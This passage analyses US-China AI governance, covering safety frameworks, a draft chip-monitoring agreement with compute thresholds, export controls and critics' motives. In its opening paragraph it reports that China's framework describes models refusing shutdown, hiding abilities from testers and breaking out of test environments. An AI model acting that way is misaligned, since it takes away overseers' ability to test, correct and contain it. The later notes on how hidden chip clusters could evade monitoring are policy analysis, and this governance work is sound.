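Chinese officials also take the loss of human control seriously. The first version of their AI safety framework raised this risk in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), though Thorbecke credits the September 2026 version with adding it. The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from the national standards committee TC260, describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments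 into real systems. It also warns that AI's growing ability to improve itself may put it beyond human control, and calls for work on shared standards for catastrophic risks. But the framework is guidance, and it calls innovation the top priority.

The two countries have therefore regulated different things.

| Rule | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Filing a service before public launch | Required | No federal requirement |
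| Labels on AI-generated content | Required | No federal requirement |
| Published safety assessments | Voluntary, and becoming more common | Required of the largest developers in California |
| Independent evaluators inside companies | Not proposed; developers may hire outside assessors | Voluntary at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Wait between generations of models | None | Voluntary at Anthropic |

Chinese companies have little reason to ask other countries to copy China's existing rules. The filing and labelling rules apply to services offered in China, where the strictest American developers don't compete. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said the company had barred customers in China and companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. A label that a Chinese developer must use at home doesn't put it at a disadvantage when it sells abroad.

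That could change, because Chinese officials are planning a law that covers AI's whole life cycle. If it required costly tests before a company could train or export a model, Chinese companies would have a reason to seek matching rules for their American rivals, which the law would not bind. Thorbecke reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the developer Zhipu, has already said that AI systems that improve themselves will require international cooperation, but he was speaking about safety, not about a burden on his company.

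For now, most Chinese companies care more about catching up. According to the Chinese news site iFeng, Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in October that Chinese developers felt AI's risks less strongly than American ones and had to improve their models first. He expected them to share the Americans' view once their models had caught up. This suggests that Chinese companies would more readily accept a rule triggered by a model's abilities than one that applied immediately. But American companies would gain little from such a rule, because it would bind them first and leave their competitors free to catch up.

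Incident reporting might be the easiest rule for the US and China to match. California already requires it. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reports that Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that incident reports should be mandatory. He also wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident. At the same forum, Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, said "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

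### Whether anyone could check

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that countries may need international monitoring where each has an incentive to undercut the others' rules. The options range from letting countries report on themselves to inspecting large data centres. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which is close to the strict end, the United States and China would lead a coalition that monitors AI through its chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

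The draft sets two thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training below 10^22 operations would be unrestricted, training between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and training above 10^24 would be illegal. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold that triggers the EU's strictest duties and a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53. It would have outlawed DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The draft sets the limit so low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

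Governments would find existing chips through company records, intelligence, power consumption and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then check whether monitored chips were training new models or only running old ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

By a rough calculation that assumes each H100 performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations but only two weeks to reach 10^22. A hidden cluster of that size could easily do some training that required approval, but it could not quickly produce a model above the upper limit. To do that, a cheat would have to link many such clusters or hide a larger one.

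Better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations, so a fixed limit on operations becomes weaker over time. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research is much harder to monitor than chips, because an inspector can count the chips in a building, but a few researchers may leave little evidence of their work. Illegal CFC-11 took years to trace even though it shows up in air samples.

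Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up the American lead and some useful AI, impose costs on industry, risk leaking sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also accept that the political will for it doesn't exist. In his November essay, Amodei argued against any such halt because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. Gao's position also conflicts with the draft, since a limit on operations restricts ordinary progress as well as systems that rewrite their own goals. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody can yet predict which systems will be dangerous.

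No AI company would support this draft merely to bind its competitors, because its requirements go far beyond those any of them faces at home. A mutual wait would be closer to what Anthropic wants, but harder to check in one respect, because inspectors would have to know what a new model was being used for as well as how many chips trained it. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying such commitments. Observers on tuna boats did a similar job. But the American and Chinese governments would each have to trust the evaluators inside the other country's companies, and each might fear that the other's evaluators were spies.

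### Chips as leverage

Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States could control in keeping its lead. The United States could use that control to win an agreement or to stay ahead without one, but it can't fully do both. The chip controls would give China a reason to accept limits on its developers only if accepting them led to looser controls. The Montreal Protocol worked this way, since countries that complied escaped its trade restrictions.

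*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes a September dispute over an essay in which Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, called for an AI slowdown. The essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's foreign ministry dismissed his warning as fearmongering, according to *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026). China's own safety framework lists export controls by "individual countries" as a risk to the AI supply chain.

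Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Equal waits would keep it there if each side started with its current models. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development and then offer to drop the threat in exchange for mutual pacing, which is useful only if Washington would actually drop it.

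Relaxing the controls also has a drawback, because more chips would help Chinese developers catch up, and a smaller lead leaves less time to detect cheating. Better monitoring could ease this problem. A hearing transcript from the U.S. Congress (2025) describes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require advanced chips to verify their location. Its sponsors wanted to stop smuggling, but similar technology might let the United States sell chips that inspectors could monitor. Knowing a chip's location alone would not be enough, since a Chinese company can rent chips in another country.

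The US government has shown little interest in such a trade. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Kanchwala reports that the officials responsible for the new AI dialogue do not seem to have held a follow-up meeting there. US exporters waited until 1993 for a government that would press hard for a bribery treaty, but a six-month lead would not last nearly that long.

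### What critics think the companies want

Companies that sincerely fear AI would probably accept some disadvantages before their competitors do. Anthropic has delayed a training run and let in outside evaluators. Altman says slowing down has hurt OpenAI's competitive position. Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, notes that AI stocks fell after the September statements, when both companies were preparing to go public. This was an odd time to frighten investors if the companies were seeking commercial advantage. Martin also thinks the companies face a prisoner's dilemma.

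Global Times doubts that the AI companies calling for a slowdown will slow down at all. Its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) points out that these companies were expanding their computing power and releasing new models, and concludes that they want to protect their market dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in the article, said they "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence against the strong version of this claim. But the delay is a modest sacrifice, and a company can fear its product and still hope that competitors will bear most of the burden of making it safe.

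The charge of regulatory capture fits some proposals better than others. Rules that require tests and audits may protect large companies from smaller competitors, because large companies can spread the cost over more revenue. A company that delays alone helps everyone behind it, whereas a delay imposed on all companies preserves their ranking, which suits the leader. Gong objected to letting powerful people with vested interests set the pace of AI. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

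Many Chinese commentators see the slowdown as a way to contain China. Anthropic openly wants to preserve the American lead, and Amodei argues that this lead gives democracies room to slow down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination. One way to tell whether a company wants safety or containment would be to ask if it would accept looser chip controls in return for limits on Chinese developers that inspectors could verify. Anthropic has so far asked for both the controls and the limits.

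Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia thinks China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). His view makes a coalition of democracies look more practical, but Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that it could not see into the places where some of the greatest risks arise, and that countries with no part in writing its rules would have less reason to follow them. He wants the United Nations to begin work on verification that rivals could accept, as they did for nuclear weapons. He admits that a similar effort for biological weapons collapsed in 2001 after a decade of talks, but takes this as a reason to start early.

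A coalition can still be a useful first step if outsiders later have a reason to join. Trade penalties and aid helped bring China into the Montreal Protocol, but China has never joined the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention. An AI coalition that excluded China because of its political system might likewise never bring it in, even if Chinese developers were willing to test their models.
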